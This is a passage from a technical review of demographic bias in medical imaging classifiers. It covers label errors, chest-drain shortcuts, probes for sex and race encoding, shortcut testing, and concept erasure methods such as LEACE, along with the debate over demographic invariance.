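Label errors could also create a gap if they are more common in one sex. Suppose a network's true AUROC is 0.85 for both sexes, and the only label errors are diseased images marked as healthy. If these make up 5% of the men's "healthy" images and 15% of the women's, the formula given earlier for errors in recorded race gives measured AUROCs of 0.83 for men and 0.80 for women.

The available checks found little sign of such a difference. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), by Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, a radiologist reread 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that software had labelled "no finding". Only 64.1% of the labels were correct, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the sexes. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), by Mottez, Fay and colleagues, measured how often eight radiologists disagreed with their majority about CheXpert patients,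 and found rates of 9.3% for men and 9.6% for women.

Neither check covers the NIH collection, where the large pneumothorax gap appeared and where Weng and colleagues suspect the most label errors. Rereading reports also cannot uncover disease the original radiologist missed, and a panel can agree on a wrong answer. If breast tissue makes radiologists overlook disease in women, anatomy could cause the gap by making women's labels less accurate, and cropping the images would not remove the gap.

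### Chest drains

Weng and colleagues concluded that unknown features of the datasets caused the gap. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, identified a likely feature for pneumothorax. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. A network can learn to detect the drain, which is a shortcut because the drain appears only after someone has decided to treat the patient.

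The networks were more confident that a patient had pneumothorax when a drain was visible. This was true in both collections, for both sexes, and whether or not the patient had the disease. Drains were also unevenly distributed between men and women.

| Images with a visible drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
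| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

By the formula used earlier for X-ray views, these figures imply that a classifier that only detects drains would have an AUROC in CheXpert of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. In the NIH collection, nobody had labelled drains in the images without pneumothorax. If drains were equally common in both sexes in those images, the classifier would score about 0.03 higher for men. Reliance on drains would therefore favour women in CheXpert and men in the NIH collection, which is the reversal that Weng and colleagues observed.

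Olesen and colleagues tested whether drains explain the sex gap in CheXpert by equalising the share of men and women with drains in the test set. The gap was significant before this change (p < 0.001) but not after (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains cause much of the gap, though some gap may remain despite the non-significant result. Non-experts supplied some of the drain labels, and the researchers excluded images on which the labellers disagreed. Rates of other diseases also differed between the images that the networks handled well and badly, so those diseases could contribute to the gap.

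For atelectasis, in which part of the lung is airless, the suspected shortcut is heart monitor cables. Olesen and colleagues grouped images with similar representations and labelled 100 from each of the best and worst groups. Among images without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% from the worst group and 10% from the best. Among images with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% from the worst group and 99% from the best. The network evidently associated cables with the disease, but the researchers give no count of cables by sex, so the link to the sex gap remains a hypothesis.

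### The same question in skin lesions

Photographs of skin lesions allow a check that breast shadows cannot affect. Raumanns and colleagues removed every patient who had more than one image, which left 35,884 lesions. They then used linear programming, a method for finding the largest selection that meets a set of constraints, to build training sets with seven different mixes of men and women. Each set had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and, within each sex, equal numbers of patients above and below 60. These steps guard against repeated images and age differences, but not against differences in where the lesions were on the body or who took the photographs.

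The results partly resemble those of Larrazabal and colleagues. The ordinary network did better on men when men made up 75%, 95% or 100% of the training set, and slightly better on women when trained only on women. But when women made up 75% or 95% of the training set, the network did about equally well on both sexes. If the training mix alone caused the gap, it should have done better on women in those cases too. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that networks pick up cues specific to men, such as body hair, but did not test this. They also ran no significance tests. Each test set had 632 images per sex, so chance alone could shift the gap on one set by about 0.04 in either direction.

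The gap also depended on the source of the test images. It was smaller in an Italian collection of images taken with the same kind of skin microscope, and the effect of the training mix was weaker in smartphone photographs from Brazil.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, trained networks on the Brazilian photographs themselves and got a different result. Changing the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% had no significant effect, yet the networks scored higher for men, with an average AUROC of 0.758 against 0.716 for women. Pedersen and colleagues call this difference significant, but they tested their 50 networks on only two sets of 104 patients. Treating the networks' scores as independent is the same mistake as counting many images of one patient as many patients. With about 104 patients of each sex, a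 gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

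## Whether a diagnostic model uses the demographic information it holds

A network can diagnose women less accurately than men without using their sex, for example because it relies on chest drains that are more common in one group. It can also hold information about sex without using it for diagnosis. A probe tests only whether a classifier can recover sex from the representation, so checking whether the diagnosis depends on sex requires a different test.

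### Two networks with one encoder

Suppose an encoder turns each X-ray into two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Networks A and B share this encoder but have different final layers. Network A computes its disease score as h₁ + h₂, and network B as 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂.

| Patient | h₁ | h₂ | Probe for sex (h₁ − h₂) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with the disease | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Man with the disease | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
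| Healthy woman | 0 | −2 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Healthy man | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −3 |

The probe separates women from men perfectly. Network A uses both of the numbers that the probe uses, but it does not score patients differently by sex if they have the same disease status. Network B gives women 2 points more than men. With a decision threshold of 2, network A detects the disease in both sexes, but network B misses it in men.

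In general, a final layer with weights w gives women and men of the same disease status average scores that differ by

w · (average representation of women − average representation of men).

This is zero when the weights are at right angles to the difference between the averages, as in network A. The probe gives the same result for both networks because it is applied to the encoder, which they share.

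### Reusing a frozen disease network

Gichoya and colleagues showed that a network trained to detect disease also holds information about race, and warned that it might use this information. To find out what such a result means, Glocker and colleagues trained a standard network with a 1,024-number representation to detect 14 conditions in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They then froze the encoder and trained a new final layer to predict race or sex.

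They repeated this with three other encoders. The first was trained to detect disease using data from White patients only. The second was trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The third was untrained, with random weights. The table gives AUROCs for race in CheXpert, with each group scored against the other two.

| Frozen encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
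| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The encoder trained on photographs did as well as the ones trained on disease. For sex, it scored above 0.90, as did the encoders trained on disease in all patients and in men only. A network's general descriptions of shape and texture can therefore contain this much information about race and sex even if its training did not reward learning it.

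The similar scores are good evidence that disease training did not strengthen the encoding of race, but a final layer can use information that was in the encoder from the start. Networks A and B, for example, encode sex equally well, but only one of them uses it. Sutariya and Petersen therefore go too far when they take the scores to mean that disease detectors learned racial shortcuts "only to a minor degree, if at all".

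### Looking along the direction of disease

Glocker and colleagues therefore examined how the representation encodes demographic information. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which patients' representations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are called components. In a network trained to detect disease, the first few components should mainly separate ill patients from healthy ones. If women and men also differ along those components, the diagnosis may depend on sex.

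To compare groups, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of each group with a value of x or less. They ran the tests on CheXpert patients, after evening out age and disease rates between racial groups, and corrected the p-values for the number of comparisons.

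The first component separated patients with pleural effusion from those with no finding. It showed no detectable difference between women and men (p = 1.00) or between Black and White patients (p = 0.42), but it did show one between Asian and Black patients (p = 0.019). Younger patients clustered with those who had no finding, so the network may well use age.

The network's final scores are more direct evidence because they draw on the whole representation. Women's and men's scores did not differ detectably for either label. For pleural effusion, however, Black patients' scores differed from those of both other groups (p < 0.001). Glocker and colleagues report no strong evidence that the network uses race, but they caution that their method could miss weak links. The difference in effusion scores could arise because the network uses race, or because effusions are smaller or labels less accurate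 in one group.

The team also trained a single network to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease no better than the ordinary network, which suggests that sex and race add little to the diagnosis, although, as Glocker and colleagues acknowledge, a network that already used both would not gain from the extra labels either. In the combined network, the first principal component mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. Principal components are at right angles by construction, so their separation proves little. No two groups differed detectably along the disease component, which is more informative.

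### Evening out the test patients

Earlier studies reported that chest X-ray networks make different errors in different racial groups, possibly because the networks use race. Glocker and colleagues checked whether the make-up of the test set could explain the differences instead. They resampled its patients with replacement so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease rates. They set one threshold for all patients, at which the network wrongly flagged 20% of those without the label.

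| Measure | White, original | White, resampled | Black, original | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding" false positives, CheXpert | 20% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| "No finding" false positives, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| Effusions detected, CheXpert | 77% | 78% | 71% | 72% |
| Effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 85% | 79% | 80% |

A false positive for "no finding" is an ill patient whom the network classifies as healthy. Resampling removed the racial difference in these errors in CheXpert and most of it in MIMIC-CXR. The false-positive rate counts only ill patients, so a change in the share of healthy patients could not by itself have reduced the difference. Age is a more likely reason, since the Black patients were younger and the network appears to associate youth with health. If so, the difference came from the network's use of age rather than race. It would still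 harm patients, because resampling the data does not change the ages of a hospital's Black patients.

Networks trained on one collection and tested on the other showed nearly the same differences. This suggests that the differences come from the test patients rather than from a pattern the networks learned from one hospital's data. Label errors are another possible cause, and resampling cannot correct them.

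The difference in detecting effusions remained. In CheXpert, the network was also slightly worse at ranking Black patients, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.87 for White patients. In MIMIC-CXR, it was slightly better at ranking Black patients (0.90 against 0.89) but gave them lower scores, which led to fewer detections and fewer false alarms.

### A foundation model from Google

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) applied the same inspection to an encoder that Google had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Outside researchers could submit images and receive representations, but could not retrain the encoder. The team used 127,118 CheXpert images from 42,884 patients to compare the encoder with its own earlier disease network, which it had trained on CheXpert.

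The researchers compared women with men, and each pair of racial groups, along the first three principal components. Of these 12 comparisons, 10 were significant for the foundation model and 4 for the CheXpert network. Women and men differed significantly along all three of the foundation model's components but none of the CheXpert network's. Keeping only one image per patient did not change the conclusions.

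These counts are a poor guide to the size of the differences. With 1,000 patients in each racial group, an uncorrected test becomes significant when two bell curves are about 0.15 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of only 0.54. Correcting for the number of tests means the difference must be somewhat larger, but a significant result can still reflect a small shift.

The team then trained classifiers on the frozen representations and measured Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Compared with the average over all groups, the foundation model's J for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower in women, and its J for effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% lower in Black patients. The figures in the next table are for the simplest classifier and come from the study's preprint, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022).

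| Label | Group | J, CheXpert network | J, foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | Women | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| No finding | Men | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pleural effusion | Black | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Pleural effusion | White | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Enlarged heart | Black | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | White | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Collapsed lung | Black | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Collapsed lung | White | 0.55 | 0.44 |

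For "no finding" and effusion, the representations that differed more between groups also came with larger performance gaps. The other two labels fit this pattern less well. Black and White patients had the same J for an enlarged heart. For a collapsed lung, the foundation model did better on Black patients, and it did equally well on women and men (0.49) although their representations differed along every component. Group differences in a representation are therefore a reason to check performance, but they do not predict which group a model will do worse on, or for which disease.

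The comparison also rests on only two models, which differ in much more than how strongly they encode race and sex. The CheXpert network could adjust its whole encoder to the hospital's images, while the foundation model's encoder stayed frozen. The foundation model did worse overall, and Glocker and colleagues suggest that freezing its encoder may explain part of the gap. They also suggest that its 700,000 or more training images from India may have contributed to the racial differences.

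The preprint also contains a clue about the CheXpert network. The next table shows, for each group, the share of its training images that had a label and its false-positive rate on the balanced test set.

| Label | In training, Black | In training, White | False positives, Black | False positives, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 20% | 12% | 25% | 18% |
| Pleural effusion | 33% | 41% | 18% | 21% |
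| Collapsed lung | 6% | 10% | 17% | 22% |

False positives for each disease were more common in the group that had that disease more often in the training data. This could happen if the network used race as evidence of disease. It could also happen if the network ignored race, as long as a group with more heart disease also had more borderline hearts among the patients not labelled as having it. Researchers have to change how much information about race the network encodes to tell these explanations apart.

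### Strengthening and weakening the encoding

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, made such a change. Their networks have one encoder and two final layers, one for the disease and one for an attribute such as age. In training, the encoder's weights move in the direction that reduces

disease error + λ × age error.

A positive λ makes the encoder record age more strongly. A negative λ pushes it to discard information about age, a technique called gradient reversal. With λ at zero, the encoder learns only from the disease task. Brown and colleagues trained five networks at each of 25 values of λ. They then froze each encoder and measured how accurately a linear layer could predict age from its output.

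They also measured how much each network's error rates varied with age. They fitted one logistic curve for patients with the disease and another for patients without it, each giving the chance of a positive result at each age. The network's unfairness score is the average of the two slopes, ignoring their signs. A score of 0.01 means the odds of a positive result change by about 10% per decade of age.

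If a network uses age as a shortcut, its unfairness should increase with how strongly it encodes age. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks encoding the attribute more strongly were less fair.

| Diagnosis and attribute | Training data | Rank correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age | Original | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age | Patients with effusion 11 years older | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
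| Effusion and age | Ages balanced | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | Original | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne and age | Original | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion networks were trained on chest X-rays from the NIH collection, where patients with effusion were only three years older than the others. Brown and colleagues created the other two versions of the dataset by discarding selected patients. As expected, the test showed a strong correlation when they had created an age difference and none when they had removed it.

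The same experiment provides direct evidence that encoding age is different from using it. Networks that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years would have scored equally on a probe for age, but their average unfairness depended on their training data. It was 0.0016, or 1.6% per decade, for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384, or 47% per decade, for those trained on the skewed data.

Brown and colleagues tested the diagnosis of an enlarged heart using Black and White patients from CheXpert. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, which suggests that networks use race for this diagnosis. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so information about race was not essential.

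The acne result is less clear. A network for skin photographs was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those with other conditions. The correlation of 0.18 was not significant, and Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning is not the main cause. They suggest that acne may look different in older patients, or that the labels may be less accurate. But 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they treat as evidence of shortcut learning for effusion.

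### What the shortcut test assumes

Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of a demographic attribute that makes the network less fair without improving its accuracy much. By that definition, even a real cause of disease such as age can be a shortcut if the network gives it too much weight. Applying the definition requires deciding how much accuracy is worth keeping and which measure of fairness suits the disease.

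The test also needs recorded demographic data and a wide range of encoding strengths. If changing λ barely affects how well the encoder captures age, random variation between training runs can hide a real correlation or produce a false one. Small patient groups cause a similar problem because their error rates are too uncertain to compare. The test indicates whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much harm it does.

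A further assumption is that varying λ changes the encoding of the attribute and little else. Features that reveal age on a chest X-ray, such as a larger heart, may also be signs of disease. An encoder that discards them could become fairer because it has lost medical information. Accuracy fell when Brown and colleagues weakened the encoding of age in the original data. They excluded networks with an AUROC below 0.80, which limits but does not remove this problem.

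The p-values also treat each trained network as a separate observation, although all the networks were tested on the same patients. The p-values therefore do not show that the pattern would recur at another hospital.

### Probes on current encoders

Newer encoders also hold demographic information, in varying amounts. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, trained linear probes on three of them, using data from 15,000 patients in each of two collections. BiomedCLIP was trained on biomedical images and their captions, DINOv2 on general images, and RAD-DINO on chest X-rays. The table gives the probes' AUROCs, which for race and age are averaged over the categories.

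| Collection | Encoder | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | BiomedCLIP | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| CheXpert | DINOv2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| CheXpert | RAD-DINO | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| NIH | BiomedCLIP | 0.94 | – | 0.72 |
| NIH | RAD-DINO | 1.00 | – | 0.87 |

DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, nearly matched the chest X-ray encoder RAD-DINO on sex and race. This agrees with Glocker's result with photographs. Askari and Golnari averaged the representations of all of a patient's images, which probably raised the scores compared with probes on single images. RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert, so its scores on that dataset may be higher than on images it was not trained on.

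In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three chest radiologists to judge sex, age and race from 480 X-rays. A linear classifier on a frozen foundation model did better than the radiologists.

Chest CT gives a similar result. Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024), in *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, tested Google's CT Foundation encoder on scans from an American lung cancer screening trial. A linear classifier predicted sex from the encoder's 1,408 output values with an AUROC of 0.998. Age predictions had a root-mean-square error of 3.8 years. Everyone in the trial was between 55 and 74, so guessing the average age would have given an error of only 5.1 years. The predictions explain a little under half of the variation in age.

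The encoder tested by Zheng and colleagues does capture information about race, since the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.86 for Black patients and 0.93 for Asian patients. Zheng and colleagues report that the encoder did not predict race accurately, on the grounds that the classifier labelled only 18% of Black patients correctly. But about 94% of the scans came from White patients, and a classifier trained on such data will label nearly everyone White.

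### Measuring use by removing the attribute

Yeonsu Kim, Yangwon Kim and colleagues (2026) measured encoding and use side by side in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They ran 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images from 60,518 patients through six frozen encoders, none of which had trained on that collection. For each attribute a, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the representation h from a, and subtracted the prediction:

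h̃ = h − ĥ(a).

For an attribute with two values, such as recorded sex, this brings the two groups' average representations almost exactly together. The researchers then trained one logistic regression to detect a disease from h and another to detect it from h̃. They defined the dependence of the diagnosis on the attribute as

AUROC(h) − AUROC(h̃).

They did this for each pairing of 24 attributes, including 20 medical conditions from hospital records, with 10 X-ray findings. With six encoders, that made 1,440 combinations. The table gives averages over findings and encoders.

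| Attribute | How well a probe recovers it | Drop in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUROC 0.942 | < 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | AUROC 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Acute kidney injury | AUROC 0.708 | 0.011 |
| Age | R² 0.555 | 0.012 |
| Atrial fibrillation | AUROC 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Heart failure | AUROC 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to recover but among the least useful for diagnosis. The odds ratio, which is the odds of a finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among those without it, was a better predictor of the drop. The size of its logarithm explained 51% of the variation in the drops. Among the attributes with two values, encoding strength explained less than one further percentage point. The attributes ranked in nearly the same order for all six encoders, so the ranking seems to come from the patients and their diseases rather than the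 encoder's design.

The analysis could be circular, because a doctor can record heart failure after seeing signs of it on the X-ray. When Kim and colleagues left out the conditions that doctors diagnose partly from images, the relation between odds ratio and dependence barely changed. They could not test the relation at a second hospital, because no public collection elsewhere links chest X-rays to such detailed records.

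The small average for race is consistent with Brown's finding for enlarged hearts. In CheXpert, radiology reports mentioned an enlarged heart in 20% of images from Black patients and 12% of those from White patients, an odds ratio of about 1.8. Kim and colleagues report that race was associated with only a few of their ten findings, so the average over all ten can be small even if the effect on one is larger.

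Their diagnostic models also had an average AUROC gap of 0.069 between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups, far more than the drop of 0.0015. This comparison overstates the contrast, because the best and worst of four groups will differ by chance, and each group's average over all findings and encoders was between 0.752 and 0.767. Still, removing race changed the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070 in the six main encoders. The change was small partly because subtracting the same list of numbers from every Black patient's representation cannot change how a given linear classifier ranks Black patients among themselves. Their AUROC can change only because the new classifier has different weights.

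The method also removes attributes only linearly. A small neural network could still recover sex from the altered representations with an AUROC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. A linear classifier can use little of what remains, but a hospital might retrain the whole encoder, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether their results hold in that case. As a partial check, they removed five of the attributes with a non-linear method. Heart failure and age again mattered most, and sex and race least.

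More basically, AUROC does not detect every way a network can use demographic information. In the invented example, network B ranks all ill patients above all healthy ones, so its AUROC is 1.0. Removing sex and retraining would leave the AUROC at 1.0, so the measured dependence would be zero, even though network B misses the disease in men at a threshold of 2. Real networks can behave similarly. When Askari and Golnari erased sex, race and age together, AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, but the networks became less likely, relative to the largest age group, to call ill patients under 40 healthy.

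## Removing demographic information from a representation

Erasing demographic information from a representation is a useful experiment because, if that information causes a gap in error rates, erasing it should change the gap. Some researchers also recommend erasure as a remedy, while others argue that it can discard information needed for diagnosis.

### Linear concept erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, describe least-squares concept erasure, a method that hides an attribute from every linear probe. It enforces one condition: each number in the representation must have zero covariance with the attribute. For sex, with Z = 1 for women and 0 for men, and p the share of women,

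Cov(hᵢ, Z) = p(1 − p) × (average hᵢ in women − average hᵢ in men).

Zero covariance therefore means that women and men have the same average on every entry.

If each entry has the same average for both sexes, so does a linear probe's score, because the score is a weighted sum of the entries. Training penalises wrong scores with a convex function, and the average of a convex function is never lower than its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). The probe would therefore do at least as well if it gave everyone the same score. On the data used to fit the eraser, a fully trained logistic regression does give everyone the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

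The eraser is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the average representation. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, LEACE removes a single direction out of hundreds, and no other linear eraser changes the representation less. Fitting it requires each patient's recorded sex, but applying it to a new image does not.

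Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose one entry is 0 for every man, −2 for half of the women and +2 for the other half. The average is 0 for both sexes, so no weighted sum can separate them, but a network that squares the entry can separate them perfectly. The guarantee against weighted sums also doesn't extend to new patients, because the averages for men and women in a new group will differ a little by chance.

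### Erasing sex, race and age

Askari and Golnari used LEACE to jointly erase sex, race and age in the experiment mentioned earlier. They fitted the eraser on all of their CheXpert patients, including the test patients, because they were running an experiment, not building a clinical tool. The table gives AUROCs for new probes trained before and after erasure.

| Encoder and attribute | Linear, before | Linear, after | Neural network, before | Neural network, after |
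|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| BiomedCLIP, race | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP, age | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.820 | 0.561 |
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| RAD-DINO, race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO, age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |

Erasing sex from RAD-DINO should have lowered the linear probe's score for sex to about 0.5, but it fell only to 0.683. Askari and Golnari suggest that this is because they fitted the eraser on single images and the probes on each patient's average. Patients with many images count for more when the eraser is fitted, so the averages for the two sexes can match across images but still differ across patients. The neural network's score barely changed after the erasure.

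They then trained small neural networks to diagnose disease from the original and the erased representations, and compared underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients classified as healthy. The next table shows how much higher this share was in other groups than in the largest group, which was patients aged 60 to 80 for age and White patients for race.

| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
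|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

The gap for the youngest patients shrank with both encoders, and more with BiomedCLIP, which had also lost more of its age information. This is fairly good evidence that the networks had been using youth as a sign of health. Diagnostic AUROC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. For patients of 80 and over, the BiomedCLIP gap went from −0.027 to +0.035, so the network went from missing illness less often in these patients to missing it more often.

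Each result averages three training runs, and the confidence intervals are based on only those three values. For BiomedCLIP, the interval for the reduction in the under-40 gap runs from 0.073 to 0.153. The runs used the same 15,000 patients, so we can infer little from the intervals about other hospitals. The reduction in the Black–White gap could be due to chance. Erasing three attributes at once makes it hard to tell which one mattered, and erasing age also removes any sign of disease that varies with age. The experiment provides the least evidence about sex, because the sex gap was near zero from the start and RAD-DINO retained nearly all of its information about sex afterwards.

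### When a normal heart depends on sex

Removing demographic information can harm diagnosis, as in this invented example. Healthy hearts have an average size of 100 units in women and 120 in men, and a disease adds 20 units in both sexes. Heart sizes are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 10. The disease affects 10% of women and 30% of men. A representation has two entries: heart size and a clear clue to sex, such as breast tissue.

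| Information available | Cut-off | Ill women found | Ill men found | Healthy women flagged | Healthy men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart size and sex | 110 for women, 130 for men | 84% | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| Heart size only | 120 | 50% | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| Both entries after LEACE | 110 on the women's scale | 84% | 73% | 16% | 8% |

Hiding signs of the patient's sex, for example by cropping out the breasts, harms diagnosis the most. A heart of 120 units is normal for a man but enlarged for a woman, and without those signs the network can no longer distinguish the two cases.

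LEACE does better because it uses the clue before erasing it, lowering men's heart sizes until both sexes have the same average. This is almost the correction a doctor would make. But men's hearts are 24 units larger on average, with 20 units due to anatomy and (0.30 − 0.10) × 20 = 4 due to their higher rate of disease. LEACE removes all 24, so every man's heart looks 4 units too small and the network misses more ill men.

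In general, the error equals the difference in disease rates times the effect of the disease on the score. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, derive this rule for linear classifiers and test it on a much stronger association, between collapsed lungs and chest drains. In their 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, about 88% of the images with a drain showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasing the drain from RAD-DINO's representations should therefore lower the scores of patients with drains by about 77% of the gap between the scores of ill and healthy patients. After erasure, the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. The AUROC of a small neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, because it could still use information the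 linear eraser had left behind.

To fix this, He and colleagues propose matching the averages separately among ill and healthy patients. In the heart example, this would remove the 20 units due to anatomy and keep the 4 due to disease. On the Dunedin images, it raised the linear AUROC back to 0.865. Fitting this eraser requires diagnoses as well as the attribute. Only about 100 training images showed a drain without a collapsed lung, so part of the correction was poorly estimated.

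Disease rates usually differ much less between demographic groups than between patients with and without a drain. In CheXpert, the rates of the enlarged-heart label for Black and White patients differ by 8 percentage points, so the shift would be only 8% of the distance between ill and healthy. That fits the small losses in Askari and Golnari's experiment. The shift would be large for a disease such as breast cancer, which is rare in men.

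### The argument against invariance

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) gives a general argument against removal. If a representation has the same distribution in every group, a stricter condition than equal averages, then a network that computes its diagnosis from it must diagnose the disease in the same share of each group. If the disease is more common in one group, some of those diagnoses must be wrong.

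If a network labels the same share s of both groups as ill, and the true shares are π₁ and π₂, its error rates are at least |π₁ − s| in the first group and |π₂ − s| in the second. These add up to at least |π₁ − π₂|, which is 20 percentage points for the heart disease above. This limit matters most for very accurate networks. For enlarged hearts in CheXpert, the minimum is 8 points, and the network that Glocker and colleagues tested already made more errors than that without any erasure.

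Requiring the same distribution only among patients with the same diagnosis avoids this problem and gives the groups equal error rates. Petersen and colleagues object to this version too, because one diagnosis can cover very different patients. If the men with heart disease are sicker than the women, matching the two distributions forces the encoder to represent a severely ill man and a moderately ill woman the same way. Similarly, if breast tissue hides part of the lung, a network should be less certain about women's X-rays, and matching would remove that difference in certainty. Both versions also hold only for the dataset at hand.

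Petersen and colleagues add that a network might benefit from learning its own encoding of sex or ethnicity. It could capture only the aspects relevant to the disease, on a continuous scale, which might serve nonbinary and mixed-race patients better than the categories in a hospital record. They call this view idealised. A representation can also reveal a patient's group simply because case mix differs between groups. For these reasons, they do not regard encoding by itself as unfair.

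Parikh, Petersen and colleagues tested the argument on CheXpert in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026). They removed half of the women with the disease from the data so that disease rates differed between women and men, then trained networks with each kind of invariance to sex. The table gives their results for an enlarged heart. The calibration gap is the difference between women and men in how far the average predicted risk is from the true disease rate.

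| Training | Diagnostic AUROC | Best probe for sex | Gap in share called ill | Gap in error rates | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Invariance over all patients | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Invariance within each diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Removal did less harm here than the theory might suggest. Invariance over all patients reduced the gap in error rates but worsened calibration. The results for oedema (fluid in the lungs) were similar. One reason may be that the disease rates in women and men were not very far apart. About 12% of CheXpert images carry the enlarged-heart label, so halving the women's cases creates a difference of only about six percentage points. The networks also kept some information about sex, as the probe scores show. In a Dutch census dataset with a much larger difference between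 groups, the same method lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31.

Parikh and colleagues conclude that a network should encode no more demographic information than it needs for accurate diagnosis. They see no reason to prefer making representations invariant to demographics across all patients rather than within each diagnosis.

### The case for removal

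The main evidence for removal comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the finding, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. They probed each encoder for the attribute and compared the probe's score with the gap in underdiagnosis between two groups.

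Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks use demographic shortcuts. These correlations are weaker evidence than an erasure experiment would be, because a change in training settings can affect both the encoding and the gap.

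They also tried five alternatives to ordinary training. ReSample evens out how often the network sees each group, and GroupDRO gives extra weight to the group with the worst results. DANN trains the encoder against a second network that tries to recognise the group, and CDANN does the same while taking the diagnosis into account. The fifth method averages the network's weights during training and doesn't use group information. When ordinary networks were used to detect an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 and over. GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. But for "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, as the theory predicts.

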